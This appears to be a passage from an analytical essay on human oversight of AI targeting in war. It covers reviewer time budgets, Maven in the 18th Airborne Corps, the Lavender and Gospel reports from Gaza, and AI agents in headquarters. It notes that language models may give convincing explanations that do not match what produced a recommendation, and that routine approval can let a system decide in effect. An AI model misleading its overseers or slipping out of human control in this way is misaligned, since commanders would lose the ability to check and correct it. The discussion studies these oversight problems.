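A headquarters can calculate in advance how much time its reviewers will have for each target. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes per target. If three people must check every target, each has 4.8 minutes to do it. Stanley (2026) testified to Congress that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, so this scale is realistic for a large air campaign.

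Most of the numbers in this budget are choices:

| Change to the starting case | Minutes if one person checks | Minutes each if three people check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Reviewers spend a third of each shift on briefings, handovers and breaks | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| The software proposes 2,000 targets a day | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| The headquarters assigns 40 reviewers | 28.8 | 9.6 |
| All 20 reviewers make 1,000 decisions in an hour, the pace Army leaders want | 1.2 | 0.4 |

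In 14.4 minutes, a reviewer could compare a recent satellite picture with an old one and search for the address in public records. In 4.8 minutes, the same person might only manage to compare the pictures. In 24 seconds, they could read only the label and the recommendation. Requiring three checks leaves less time for each, so it helps only if the reviewers look at different evidence instead of all reading the same label.

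Headquarters can also divide review time unevenly among targets. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are simple enough for one five-minute check, reviewers have 52 minutes left for each of the other 200, enough for three people to spend about 17 minutes each. But headquarters may misjudge which targets are simple. The school in Minab had a military label and stood beside a naval base, so headquarters might well have classed it as simple. Sorting targets by the age of their classification and their distance from homes and schools would have been safer than sorting them by label.

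Reviewers' attention and the time available before a strike are separate limits on checking a target. A second drone flight might take two hours but need only three minutes of a reviewer's attention. The headquarters can usually wait for that flight if the target is a building, but it may have no time to check a launcher that is about to drive away, even if many reviewers are free.

An article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI with a confidence score of 0.94. A lawyer has 30 of those seconds to advise. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. Ninety seconds can be long enough to approve work that other people have checked properly, but the commander cannot find out in that time whether they did. The article suggests that the lawyer ask whether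 the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". It also proposes that a second officer approve the riskier strikes. Both ideas are sensible, but neither fits easily into 90 seconds, so a unit that adopts them would sometimes have to let a target go.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The main evidence that a small staff can keep pace comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises, its cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff to draw on and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, defence officials and contractors, and attended a development exercise in June 2023. Probasco attributes part of the gain to changes in how staff process strikes. Without Maven, they collect data, request permission and match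 weapons to targets by hand, and each handover is a chance to make a mistake. With Maven, a strike request moves up the chain of command in the same system that displays the target.

The two staff figures may not cover the same kind of work. The 20 people sat in the targeting cell, while the 2,000 were staff whose work benefited the older cell. At least 21 software and AI companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the corps's system, and none of their engineers are counted among the 20. Some of the work therefore moved from soldiers to contractors, who did much of it before the exercise began. Bode's idea of distributed agency is useful here because a count of the people in the room leaves out everyone who decided how the software would find and sort targets.

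The comparison also lacks an error rate. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it targeted. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which could show whether the cell found and hit what the organisers had set out but was a poor test of whether it would recognise a school that intelligence records listed as a barracks.

A smaller staff has fewer chances to catch such a mistake by luck. If one staff member in 100 knew that a building had become a school, a staff of 2,000 would include about 20 such people, while a staff of 20 would probably include none. In a large headquarters, though, the right person might never see the target. With the same software, the corps could also have kept 200 people and had most of them check targets. In the time budget, 200 reviewers would have 144 minutes for each target.

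### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the most disputed case of humans approving targets recommended by machines. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to attack, while Lavender lists people whom the military suspects of belonging to armed groups. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the military had relied heavily on Lavender's lists. According to those reports, Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10 per cent of them wrongly, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* repeats a claim that, in practice, this check amounted to confirming that the target was male.

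The Israel Defense Forces acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". According to The Cove, they said their systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

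Neither side has published records that would settle the matter. Even if the systems were designed as Israel describes, the reported practice could still have occurred, because a busy unit can treat a reference database as a list of targets. The six anonymous officers may have described their own units accurately without knowing what other units did. Logs of how long each approval took and what the officer opened beforehand would be much better evidence than either account.

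If the reports were right, the number of names alone would not explain the haste. The 20 reviewers in the time budget could check 37,000 names in 37 days at 14.4 minutes per name. Names would not come up for attack at an even rate, but the military could have checked many of them in advance. The reported check was also badly suited to the likely mistakes. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a woman is using the phone, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male civil servant with similar contacts.

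Kahn and colleagues' explanation leads to a different criticism. If commanders knowingly accepted a low level of confidence, they exercised control by setting a policy that allowed more mistakes. Meaningful human control does not guarantee restraint, because the people in control may be willing to accept heavy civilian losses.

The Cove's article argues that an army using such recommendations on a large scale needs a written procedure for approving them, whether officers had 20 seconds or 200. This conclusion is modest but useful, because investigators cannot tell whether an officer skipped a check unless the rules required it.

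### Relying on subordinates and relying on software

The Lavender reports describe an extreme version of Huelss's worry that approval without independent knowledge is not control. If officers cannot tell which strikes to refuse, their approval gives the decisions authority without improving them. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that when an algorithm flags a building, it shapes the officer's judgement as well as informing it, and that people may question its output less because it seems neutral.

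Commanders have always approved things they could not check. A general who accepts a colonel's plan to put artillery in a village, for example, has not visited the village. This is an objection to the view that control requires independent knowledge of every detail, since by that standard no general has ever controlled an army.

Defenders of the argument reply that a commander can question, train and punish a colonel. Software differs in all three respects, though the differences are not always disadvantages.

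Questioning people works partly because they volunteer doubts. At Kunduz, the American pilots repeatedly asked about the lorry drivers and offered to scatter the crowd before anyone dropped a bomb. Bode notes that AI systems tend to be unable to say "I don't know". A conventional detector gives a confidence score but cannot flag that something about the scene looks odd. A language model can answer questions at length, but its explanation may not match what produced the recommendation.

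Software is in some ways easier to train than junior officers. The 18th Airborne Corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, and a correction to a detector can reach every headquarters that uses it, faster than anyone could correct thousands of lieutenants. But a lieutenant who learns that a building has become a school will usually understand why that matters for the next building, while developers have to test whether a detector's improvement carries over to other cases. A commander also depends on a contractor to retrain the software.

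The comparison with a colonel is weakest on accountability. Fear of a court martial gives a colonel a reason to check the map again, which software lacks. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people decide to build, buy and deploy every system, so there is always a chain of human responsibility. That is true, but the chain can be long, and investigators may stop at the person who pressed the button. Bode uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little influence over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Dorsey and Moffett stress that relying on AI does not absolve commanders. If so, a fair system would also have to give commanders the information and time to avoid the mistakes they will answer for.

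The argument therefore fails as a general rule, but it identifies a real problem. Commanders do not need independent knowledge of each target if they have good grounds for trusting the process that produced the target. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A commander who cannot judge any single target may still control a campaign, for example by noticing that strikes on a certain kind of building often kill civilians and suspending such strikes.

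That kind of control fails if nobody reports the results. A headquarters that does not investigate where its bombs fell cannot discover that its process is failing, however carefully officers approve each strike. The poor American record of investigating civilian deaths therefore matters as much to control as how many seconds an officer spends looking at a screen.

An army could also measure whether officers' approval catches wrong proposals. Suppose the organisers of an exercise send a cell 1,000 proposals, including 50 that the organisers know to be wrong, and the officers reject 100. Their approval is a real check if they catch 40 of the wrong ones, but catching only 5 is no better than chance. The rejection rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so on its own it is a poor measure of control.

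### AI agents inside a headquarters

AI agents complicate the comparison with subordinates, because they take over work that staff officers do among themselves. An agent is software that pursues a goal in a series of steps, choosing for itself which sources to search and which tools to use. The Pentagon promises that its Agent Network will give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

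That assurance covers the final decision but not the ones before it. An agent that chooses which databases to search also determines what the commander will not read. Richard and colleagues argue that agents simultaneously change who decides, who talks to whom and who knows what, often without anyone in the organisation having chosen to make these changes.

In one of their scenarios, a coordinating agent divides planning among three other agents, which handle supply, strikes and reconnaissance, and then combines their answers. Each answer may be sound on its own, but they may rest on different assumptions. The supply agent might send fuel across a bridge on Tuesday, while the strike agent proposes destroying the same bridge on Monday. A logistics officer and an artillery officer planning at the same table would probably discover the conflict by talking, but agents that exchange only summaries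 don't have that conversation.

Agents can also blur the difference between what a sensor recorded and what software concluded from it. In another scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's common operating picture from one watch to the next. An officer coming on duty inherits a map that includes the agent's inferences from earlier reports but doesn't mark them as inferences. A human officer handing over the watch might have mentioned, for example, that a submarine's position on the map was a guess.

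The number of recommendations that need an answer can then depend on how fast the agents work rather than how many officers are on duty. If ten agents each produce 12 options an hour, a single officer has 30 seconds for each option. Richard and colleagues warn that people approve more as a system becomes reliable and approval becomes routine, until the system in effect makes the decisions. A headquarters can prevent this by limiting how many options the agents may submit, but it then gives up some of the speed it wanted from them.

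Richard and colleagues predicted these scenarios from how agents work and from a review of 240 published testing practices, but did not test agents in a headquarters. But a defence intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme has already told reporters that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

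Mission command is a natural way to give orders to AI agents, since it sets out a purpose, limits and occasions for reporting back. But it also makes it hard to recognise when an agent has misunderstood the commander's intent. If an agent moves a bridge from tenth to first on a list of priorities, it may have found a new report of tanks approaching the bridge, or it may have misread what the commander wanted. The list looks the same in both cases. Asking the agent for its reasons is a weak check, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for either. It would be more reliable to have separate software log every source the agent opens. An officer could then read any report about tanks, or restore the bridge's old ranking before any unit moves if the log contains nothing new about it.
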